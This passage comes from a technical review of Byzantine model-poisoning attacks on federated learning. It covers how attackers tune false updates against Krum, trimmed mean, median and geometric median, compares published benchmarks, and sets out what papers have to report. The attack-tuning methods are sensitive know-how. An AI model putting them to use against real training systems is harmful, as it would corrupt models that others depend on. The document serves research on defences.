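An attacker that knows the aggregation rule can exploit how the rule treats large values. Against ClippedGossip, a message beyond the clipping radius has the same effect as one exactly at the radius, so the attacker can send an arbitrarily large message without searching for the best size.

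Trimming discards the most distant values, so the best false message often lies just inside the cut. In the Dissensus example, a client holding 0 has honest neighbours at 3 and 6 and discards the model farthest from its own. If the attacker sends −5.9, the client discards the honest 6 and moves to −0.73, but if the attacker sends −6.1, the client discards the false value and moves to 2.25.

The trimmed mean can behave either way, depending on the version. Suppose one Byzantine client joins the six honest ones from before and sends 4 − ζ. The version that trims by rank cuts the largest and the smallest of the seven values. The version that trims by distance averages the n − f = 6 values nearest the median.

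| ζ | False value | Output, trimming by rank | Output, trimming by distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.17 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.4 | 3.00 |
| 3 (Min-Max) | 1 | 3.0 | 2.67 |
| 5 (Min-Sum) | −1 | 3.0 | 2.33 |
| 6.9 | −2.9 | 3.0 | 2.02 |
| 8 | −4 | 3.0 | 4.00 |
| 100 | −96 | 3.0 | 4.00 |

When the server trims by rank, any false value of 1 or less does the same damage, because the server discards it along with the 9 and averages the remaining five numbers to get 3. Min-Max therefore already does the most damage possible here, even though it doesn't use the server's rule.

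When the server trims by distance, the damage grows until the false value is as far from the median, 3, as the honest 9 is. Until then, the server discards the 9 and keeps the false value, but once the false value is farther away than the 9, the server discards it instead and returns the honest mean exactly. An attacker that tested only ζ = 1 and ζ = 100 would badly underestimate the damage this rule allows.

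The effect also depends on the direction of the attack. If the attacker pushes upwards instead, the rank version rises to at most 4.6, and the distance version never rises above 4.

### Searching with a copy of the rule

To find such an edge in a real system, the attacker runs its own copy of the aggregation rule on the honest updates and a candidate false update, looks at the output, and adjusts the strength. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr set a separate goal for each rule:

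- For Krum, they look for the largest ζ at which Krum returns the false update.
- For MultiKrum and Bulyan, they look for the largest ζ at which all f false updates survive the selection stage.
- For the trimmed mean and the median, they look for the ζ that moves the output farthest from the honest mean.

The search for a largest ζ starts high and moves down in steps that halve each time. Once it finds a strength that works, it moves up again, and it continues until the changes are negligible. For the distance version of the trimmed mean, with "the server keeps the false value" as the goal and a start at 20, the search tries 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 and 6.875, and closes in on 7. A search that only halves would stop at 5, where the output is 2.33 instead of about 2. (The printed pseudocode halves the step once too often, so it could never go below half the starting value. The description in the text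 does not have this problem.)

If the attacker knows the aggregation rule but not the honest clients' updates, it runs the same search on the updates its own clients would have sent honestly. This weakens the attack somewhat. Against Krum on handwritten digits, the attack lowered accuracy by 33.9 points with full knowledge and by 24.1 points without the honest clients' updates.

### Attacks built for one rule

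Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, had already designed attacks around particular rules. In their setting, clients send whole models. Let w be the model the server would compute without an attack, w′ the model it computes under attack, and s a vector of +1s and −1s that records whether each parameter would have risen or fallen. In each round the attacker tries to maximise

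sᵀ(w − w′)

the total movement against the direction in which training was going.

Against Krum, one Byzantine client sends a false model, equal to the current shared model minus λ · s, and the others send nearly identical vectors so that it has close neighbours. The attacker starts λ at a computed upper limit and halves it until Krum selects the false model. Fang and colleagues also tried building the false model around the one Krum would otherwise have chosen, and found this less effective.

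Attackers don't need to run a search against the trimmed mean or the median. If a parameter was about to rise, they send values below the smallest honest one, and if it was about to fall, they send values above the largest. Fang and colleagues state that this maximises the attackers' objective whatever the exact values are, which matches the flat column in the example above. The attackers still keep the false values close to the honest extremes to make them harder to detect.

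An attacker that cannot see the honest updates has to guess their extremes and the direction in which each parameter is changing. It computes the mean and standard deviation of its own clients' honestly trained models, then sends values three to four standard deviations from the mean. In one test with 100 clients, 20 of them compromised, it guessed the direction correctly for 76% of the parameters.

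The table gives the error rates, in percent, for a simple classifier of handwritten digits with 20 of 100 clients compromised:

| Rule | No attack | Attacker sees only its own clients | Attacker sees all clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 14 | 72 | 80 |
| Trimmed mean | 12 | 23 | 52 |
| Median | 13 | 19 | 29 |

False models drawn from a normal distribution fitted to the honest models had no noticeable effect on this classifier. More local training weakened the attack here too, but with ten local steps per round it still raised the error rate under median aggregation by more than 30%.

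Fang and colleagues also measured what happens when the attacker guesses the aggregation rule wrong. The attack built for Krum raised the trimmed mean's error only from 12% to 15% and the median's from 13% to 18%. The attack built for the trimmed mean raised the median's error to 20% but left Krum's at 14%. These results fit the rules' definitions. For example, a vector that is extreme in every coordinate is far from all the honest ones, so Krum is unlikely to select it.

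Stronger attacks exist, even against the rules these attacks target. In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's tests on handwritten digits, where the attacker had full knowledge, accuracy under the trimmed mean fell by 1.2 points with Fang and colleagues' attack and 11.0 points with their own. Under Krum, it fell by 20.5 and 33.9 points. They also report that the older attacks do well on the artificially mixed data of the original experiments but poorly when clients have similar data. The optimality result for the trimmed mean is consistent with these findings because it concerns the total movement of the parameters in one round, which is only a proxy for the finished model's accuracy.

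A defence added to a robust rule can introduce a new weakness. Fang and colleagues suggest that the server compute the aggregate with and without each client's model, compare the two on a small test set, and reject the f models that do the most harm. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attack this defence with enormous false updates. If the underlying rule already discards all of them, leaving one out barely changes the aggregate, so each false update appears as harmless as an honest one and some pass the filter. When the defence used the trimmed mean, their attack reduced the model's accuracy to random guessing on every dataset. They assume that the server combines the surviving updates without a robust rule, but Fang and colleagues describe applying one at that stage too.

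### Mild attacks and a four-query attack on the geometric median

The choice of attack can change which of two rules looks better. In *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik combine robust aggregation rules with Muon, a training method that rescales each matrix in the update so that all its directions carry about equal weight. Muon's update therefore depends mostly on the direction of the aggregate, not its length.

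The main experiments trained ResNet-18, an image-recognition network with 11 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 for 500 rounds. Five of the 25 clients were Byzantine, the honest clients held very different mixtures of classes, and they sent momentum vectors instead of raw gradients. The server averaged random pairs of updates before applying each rule. The attacks had fixed, mostly small strengths. The table gives percent accuracy with Muon, averaged over the ten classes and over five runs:

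| Rule | No attack | −v̄ | −0.1 · v̄ | Copies of one honest update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 89.2 | 88.3 | 88.8 | 88.2 |
| Geometric median | 88.0 | 78.4 | 83.9 | 84.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 70.3 | 28.0 | 60.3 | 64.9 |
| Krum | 54.9 | 25.8 | 22.7 | 46.7 |

The plain average did at least as well as the geometric median in all four columns and in the eight corresponding comparisons with two other training methods. Varying the size of the random groups and adding nearest neighbour mixing did not make the geometric median match the plain average under any of the three attacks.

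Two of these attacks could hardly have hurt a plain average, because their strengths of 1 and 0.1 are far below its critical strength of 4. They shrink the average to 0.6 · v̄ and 0.78 · v̄, respectively, but don't change its direction, and Muon discards the difference in length.

The study also tested the sign-aware version of A Little Is Enough, with a shift of 0.1 · √(n − f) · σ, or about 0.45σ for 20 honest clients. With Muon and the geometric median, this attack reduced overall accuracy from 88.0% to 74.0%. Accuracy on the class that the model recognised worst fell much further, from 72.4% without an attack to 25.1%, compared with 69.5% under the ordinary version. However, the ordinary version used a shift of only 0.1σ, so the sign-aware version's greater effect could come from following the signs, from the larger shift, or from both.

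For a harder test, Malinovsky and colleagues let the attacker consult the rule. They also removed a flaw in the earlier comparison, where the runs without an attack had 25 honest clients and so divided the data differently. Every run now had the same 20 honest clients plus five further messages, which were copies of the honest mean when there was no attack. In each round, the attacker saw the honest updates and the random grouping the server was about to use, and ran the geometric median on four candidates:

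1. the sign-aware shift at about 4.5σ;
2. the same shift at about 13.4σ;
3. the 13.4σ shift with 1.5 times the deviation of a different honest client added to each copy, so that the copies are not identical;
4. −5 · v̄.

The attacker sent the candidate that gave the geometric median's output the smallest inner product with the honest mean. This applies the Fall of Empires criterion to the aggregate the server would compute.

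| Rule | No attack | Four-query attack | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 88.7% | 10.0% | 78.7 points |
| Geometric median | 88.1% | 36.5% | 51.7 points |

The ranking reversed, with the plain average falling to the level of random guessing even though the attacker had chosen every message for its effect on the geometric median. Over six paired runs, the geometric median lost 27.0 points less than the plain average, with a 95% confidence interval from 20.3 to 33.8. A plain average can do very badly against these candidates. For example, five copies of −5 · v̄ among 25 updates make the average −0.2 · v̄, and since Muon ignores the length of the average, the model takes a full step backwards.

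The geometric median was clearly the better rule in this test, but an attacker with only four options still cut its accuracy by more than half.

### Why a search gives only a lower bound

An attacker can do at least as much damage as a search finds, and possibly more, because the search covers only a small part of what Byzantine clients could send. Malinovsky and colleagues say that their four candidates are neither an exhaustive search nor a worst-case adversary. Fang and colleagues use their full-knowledge attack to estimate an upper bound on the threat, but the bound applies only to their own kind of attack. They also describe the two shortcuts in their attack on Krum as suboptimal.

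Most searches fix the attack's direction and vary only its strength. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr do this because robust rules are generally not differentiable, which makes the whole vector hard to optimise. They leave finding the best direction to future work.

Their searches also give all the Byzantine clients the same message. Xu, Huang and colleagues propose an attack that requires different messages. Some of the Byzantine clients send a chosen vector, and the others send whatever makes the average of all updates equal to it. With the six honest numbers and two attackers, the first might send −1 and the second −31. The average of all eight is then −1, and a rule that discards the −31 is still left with the −1.

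Finally, these searches treat each round separately. In *PoisonedFL*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) argue that earlier attacks are less effective against defences than they could be because the malicious clients act consistently only within a round. An attacker that picks the most harmful update in each round may push the model in different directions in different rounds, so that the pushes partly cancel.

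## What results on these attacks show about a defence

Most papers that propose a defence test it against fixed versions of the standard attacks and do not search for stronger ones. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a large comparison of this kind, covering 15 attacks and 17 defences. Eight of the attacks, including sign flipping, Fall of Empires and ALIE, alter updates directly, and the other seven start by altering training data. The comparison leaves out Dissensus because all the defences rely on a server.

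Every pair of attack and defence ran on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. The clients sent either single gradients or the result of longer local training, and they held either similar data or different mixtures of classes. This gives 2,040 combinations. The table shows percent accuracy for clients that send single gradients, averaged over all the defences:

| Attack | Digits, similar data | Digits, different data | CIFAR-10, similar data | CIFAR-10, different data |
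|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9 | 93.7 | 74.7 | 63.0 |
| Sign flipping | 51.5 | 42.3 | 57.8 | 44.9 |
| Fall of Empires | 67.3 | 42.1 | 69.5 | 55.3 |
| ALIE | 88.7 | 31.6 | 74.4 | 57.7 |

Sign flipping, which needs the least knowledge, did the most damage of the three in every column but one. These averages mix defences that held up with others that collapsed, as the results for individual rules show. The next table averages over the eight attacks on updates and over all the settings:

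| Rule | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4 | 57.2 |
| Krum | 58.4 | 60.2 |
| Bulyan | 56.4 | 63.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1 | 61.8 |
| Geometric median | 59.5 | 66.8 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 72.5 | 68.8 |
| FLTrust | 92.0 | 72.0 |

On the digits task, four robust rules did worse than the plain average. FLTrust did best on both tasks, but its server has a small clean dataset. It weights each update by how well the update's direction agrees with a gradient from that data. When clients held different data, FLTrust was the only defence that kept an average accuracy of about 80%.

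### Opposite results for the same attack

The 2023 study by Li and colleagues, which tested eight rules against five attacks, got a very different result for ALIE from the 2025 comparison. On CIFAR-10 with similar data and single gradients, ALIE lowered the defences' accuracy by an average of 0.3 points in the 2025 comparison. In the 2023 study, it reduced the accuracy of the plain average, Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean to 10.0%, the level of random guessing.

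Both studies used batches of 64 images, but they used different networks. Li and colleagues had 5 Byzantine clients among 20, while Zhang and colleagues had 4 among 20. Zhang and colleagues also trained with a momentum coefficient of 0.9, and momentum can weaken ALIE if the clients apply it before sending their updates.

The attack strength may differ too, but neither paper reports z. Li and colleagues say it lies between 0 and 1 and typically comes from the formula for the largest safe shift. Zhang and colleagues use that formula and attribute ALIE's weak results on CIFAR-10 to the small values it gives. The formula gives z ≈ 0.16 for 4 attackers among 20 clients, 0.25 for 5 among 20, and 1.43 for 24 among 50. Raising the share of attackers and recomputing z therefore also makes each false update stronger. At z = 0.25, five attackers among 20 would move a plain average by only 0.06σ per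 round, so a collapse to 10.0% is surprising. Li and colleagues may have used a larger z, or their network may have been unusually sensitive.

Other papers set z by hand, and the values in 2026 papers alone range from 0.1 to 1.5.

Even the formula for Fall of Empires varies between papers. Li and colleagues multiply the honest mean by −ε, while Zhang and colleagues print the sum of the honest updates instead of the mean. With 16 honest clients and four attackers, the critical strength for a plain average is 4. Setting ε to 0.5 in the first formula therefore leaves the average pointing in the same direction as the honest mean. In the second formula, the same setting reverses the average, because −0.5 times the sum is −8 times the mean.

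Sign flipping can refer to different attacks, depending on how clients train. In Li and colleagues' version, a malicious client that sends a single gradient reverses it once, but one that trains locally reverses the gradient at each of its 50 steps. The plain average reached 57.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when clients sent single gradients and 10.0% when they trained locally. Local training weakened ALIE, however, which then lowered the plain average's accuracy only from 80.2% to 78.1%.

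In some settings an attack improved the model. When Li and colleagues gave clients very different mixtures of handwritten digits, Krum reached 78.6% accuracy without an attack and 93.8% under ALIE. The geometric median rose from 57.6% to 93.7%. This is probably because ALIE's false update starts from the honest mean, which represents all the clients' data better than any single client's update does. If the shift from the mean is small, a rule does better by selecting the false update than by selecting one honest client's update.

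### What a paper has to state

To make a result on one of these attacks reproducible, a paper has to state at least:

- the exact message the Byzantine clients send, and whether the attack alters gradients, momentum vectors or whole models;
- the attack strength as a number, or the full search that produced it;
- what the attacker sees, including the honest updates, the rule and any random choices the server makes;
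- how many clients take part in each round, how many of them are Byzantine, and whether these stay the same;
- how the clients' data differ, the batch size, the number of local steps, and where and how strongly momentum acts;
- the rule's own settings, such as the number of attackers it expects;
- without a server, the network, the mixing weights, the attackers' positions, and whether they send everyone a common vector;
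- the number of runs, and whether the accuracy is the best, the last or an average over several rounds.

The result also needs to be compared with runs without attackers. In Li and colleagues' most heterogeneous setting, Krum and the coordinate-wise median reached only 10.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with no attackers, while the plain average reached 81.2%. A score of 10.0% for either defence under attack in that setting would therefore not be evidence that the attack worked.

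The accuracy of a plain average under the same attack is just as important. Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026), in *PoCQ*, propose a serverless defence in which small committees of clients check each update. They tested it on images of colon tissue, with 4 Byzantine clients among 20 and different data at each client. Under ALIE the model reached 76.7%, close to the 77.6% it reached without an attack. But the committees rejected no false updates, and a plain average reached 77.0%, so the model kept its accuracy because the attack was weak.

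Accuracy can also hide damage. In one test by Li and colleagues, an attack raised the loss to their cap of 100,000, but the model still classified 92% of digits correctly because the right class kept the highest score. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* recommends reporting the mean and variation of accuracy over the last tenth of training, so that one unusually good or bad round does not decide the result.

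### The dispute over the omniscient attacker

Supporters of the omniscient attacker model rely on the worst-case argument described earlier, that a bound against an omniscient attacker also covers every attacker who knows less. Abed and colleagues follow this reasoning although their own protocol hides most of the information from attackers. Each client first publishes a hash of its update, a short fingerprint that fixes the update without revealing it. The updates go out only after every client has done this, each to a committee of four to six other clients, so an attacker cannot read the honest updates before choosing its own. In their experiments, they still gave ALIE and two other attacks every honest update of the round. They call this "a deliberate concession", made to test the defence against the strongest published attacks.

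The critics say that such attackers hardly exist. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* points out that an attacker that needs the current honest updates has to wait for the slowest client it copies from, and may then miss the server's deadline. Large systems also choose a few clients at random in each round. If the server picks 10 of 100 clients, an attacker would have to control about 70 of the 100 for at least four of them to be picked in a given round with 99% probability.

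Researchers also disagree about what share of clients an attacker could realistically compromise. In an exchange described by Li and colleagues, Shejwalkar and others put it at around 0.01%, because breaking into many devices is expensive. Cao and Gong replied that an attacker can register fake clients that run on simulators, a possibility the usual theory excludes.

Selecting clients at random weakens a small group of attackers, but it can also invalidate a defence's guarantee. If 20 of 100 clients are Byzantine and the server picks 10 per round, attackers make up half or more of the selected clients in about 2.5% of rounds, or about 25 rounds in 1,000. No aggregation rule has a guarantee in those rounds. With 5 Byzantine clients, this happens about once in 300,000 rounds. Li and colleagues had every client take part in every round to avoid the problem.

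The critics also object that defences can reduce accuracy when there are no attackers. In Abed and colleagues' tests without attackers, Krum reached 45.5% accuracy when clients held different data, compared with 77.6% for a plain average. An existing serverless defence, LBFL, excluded 81% of honest updates and reached 71.0%. Excluding clients can also help the attackers who remain. In one test, Abed and colleagues' defence removed six clients that had cast dishonest votes against others' updates, but it also suspended four honest clients. This left four attackers among 10 active clients instead of 20, and accuracy fell to 67.7%.

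Developers seem to find these drawbacks too great. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* lists 14 platforms for this kind of training, and only three offer a robust rule such as Krum or Bulyan. The study implements sign flipping, Fall of Empires and ALIE, but it reports results only for backdoor attacks against plain averaging. Those attacks became less reliable under realistic conditions, though some stayed strong.

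The two sides are partly answering different questions. A company that wants to estimate its likely losses needs a realistic number of attackers, and assuming 20% when the true figure is 0.01% would greatly exaggerate the risk. A company that wants a guarantee has to assume some limit on the number of attackers, but it gains little by also assuming that they know little.

### An attack without collusion

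Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, accept much of the critics' case but still find a serious threat. They calculate that an attacker controlling 20% of a million clients would need 200,000 devices. Coordinating those devices in every round would require a network that firewalls could detect and a single failure could bring down. In their attack, each compromised client therefore works alone. It sees only its own data and the models the server sends out, and does not know the aggregation rule.

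If φ is what the client would have sent honestly, the main version of the attack sends

φ − μ · φ/‖φ‖

This is a multiple of the client's own honest message, as in sign flipping, but the client chooses the strength μ from the history of training:

1. It records how much each parameter of the shared model changed from round to round.
2. For each parameter it computes the median change and the typical deviation from that median.
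3. It adds four times the deviation to the median.
4. It sets μ to the length of the resulting vector.

The idea is that, late in training, the distance between successive shared models is similar to the distance between honest clients' models, so a shift of this size does not stand out. The malicious clients also coordinate without exchanging messages, because those that receive the same shared models compute the same μ.

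The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, with 20% of clients malicious. For ALIE, the attacker could see the updates of all the compromised clients:

| Defence | Digits: ALIE | Digits: XFED | CIFAR-10: ALIE | CIFAR-10: XFED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 5.0 | 81.4 | 38.9 | 76.5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 8.0 | 12.2 | 18.8 | 26.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 6.9 | 15.2 | 38.6 | 51.2 |
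| MultiKrum | 7.7 | 12.5 | 22.4 | 21.9 |
| ClippedClustering | 4.6 | 80.1 | 6.6 | 63.2 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 7.4 | 8.7 | 8.8 |

ClippedClustering, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2023, limits the length of each update, groups updates by direction and averages the larger group. ALIE reduced its accuracy on digit classification by less than 5 percentage points, but an attacker with less information reduced it by 80. A defence that survives one informed attack may therefore still fail against less informed attackers. A proof that a defence withstands every possible message would cover those attackers too, but ALIE is only one of the messages an informed attacker could send.

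Only FLTrust consistently limited the damage from XFED. Mouri and colleagues object that FLTrust's clean dataset violates a basic principle of federated learning, that the server holds no client data. A server could sometimes collect suitable data elsewhere, but this is harder for hospitals, whose records are confidential.

XFED needs no coordination, but it still requires compromising many devices. Mouri and colleagues suggest that malware could spread to enough of them. If the realistic share is closer to 0.01%, their results with 20% of devices compromised have the same weakness as those of the attacks they criticise.

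### Attackers who can only poison data

Another proposal for a more realistic attacker is one that corrupts training data and leaves the client's software alone. Li and colleagues tested this with flipped labels, where an image of class 0 gets the label 9, class 1 gets 8, and so on. The client then computes its gradient honestly. The table compares percent accuracy under this attack and under sign flipping on CIFAR-10, for clients with similar data that send single gradients:

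| Rule | No attack | Flipped labels | Flipped gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 82.4 | 75.9 | 57.6 |
| Krum | 67.5 | 67.9 | 65.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 78.8 | 59.6 | 68.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.1 | 54.6 | 68.5 |

Flipping labels harmed the plain average much less than flipping gradients did, but it reduced the accuracy of the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean more. A particular data attack can therefore do more harm than a particular gradient attack, even though an attacker needs less power to poison data.

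In the worst case, restricting the attacker to poisoning data may not help the defender at all. Suppose five clients want to learn the average of the honest clients' data, and one of the five is Byzantine. Four datasets have an average of 0 and the fifth has an average of 10. If the fifth dataset is poisoned, the right answer is 0. If one of the other four is poisoned, the right answer is (0 + 0 + 0 + 10)/4 = 2.5. Every client, including the attacker, computes its update honestly from its dataset, so the server receives the same updates in both cases and any rule is wrong by at least 1.25 in one of them.

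Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* that methods designed for arbitrary Byzantine behaviour also give optimal solutions when the attacker can only poison data. The gain from assuming a weaker attacker is therefore smaller than it seems, at least when clients hold different data. In practice, though, an attacker may be unable to find data that produce the worst case.

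### Tests and proofs

A defence can pass all the standard tests and still have no robustness. For example, a server could delete every update that arrives more than once and average the rest. Honest clients with different samples almost never send identical vectors, so the server keeps all their updates. If 5 of 25 clients attack with the usual version of Fall of Empires or ALIE, they all send the same vector, so the server deletes the five copies and recovers the honest mean exactly. Under sign flipping at strength 1, the average keeps about 0.6 of the honest step and training continues. Dissensus does not apply to a server. But a single client can control this server completely by sending one enormous vector.

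Testing more attacks helps, but the results hold only for the attacks and settings tested. For example, the four-query attack on the geometric median reversed a ranking that several milder attacks had supported. Small changes in the number of attackers can matter as much. Under sign flipping, Abed and colleagues' defence kept 77.6% accuracy with 8 Byzantine clients out of 20, but only 13.2% with 10. At 10, reversed updates made up half of those the committees used for comparison, and the defence rejected 96% of honest updates.

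If its assumptions hold, a proof covers every message the Byzantine clients could send, including attacks nobody has invented yet. But the guarantee may be too loose to be useful. With 5 attackers among 25 clients and noise ten times as long as the gradient, even the best possible guarantee allows an error of 5.8 times the gradient's length, so the model could still move in the wrong direction. Experiments can show whether errors near this size occur in practice. Proofs that follow momentum over many rounds give stronger guarantees but need extra conditions, such as the same clients staying Byzantine throughout.

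A failed test is easier to interpret than a passed one, as long as the defence works when there is no attack. The failure shows that the defence does not withstand that attack in that setting. If a proof implies that it should, either the experiment violates one of the proof's assumptions, or the proof or the code contains a mistake.
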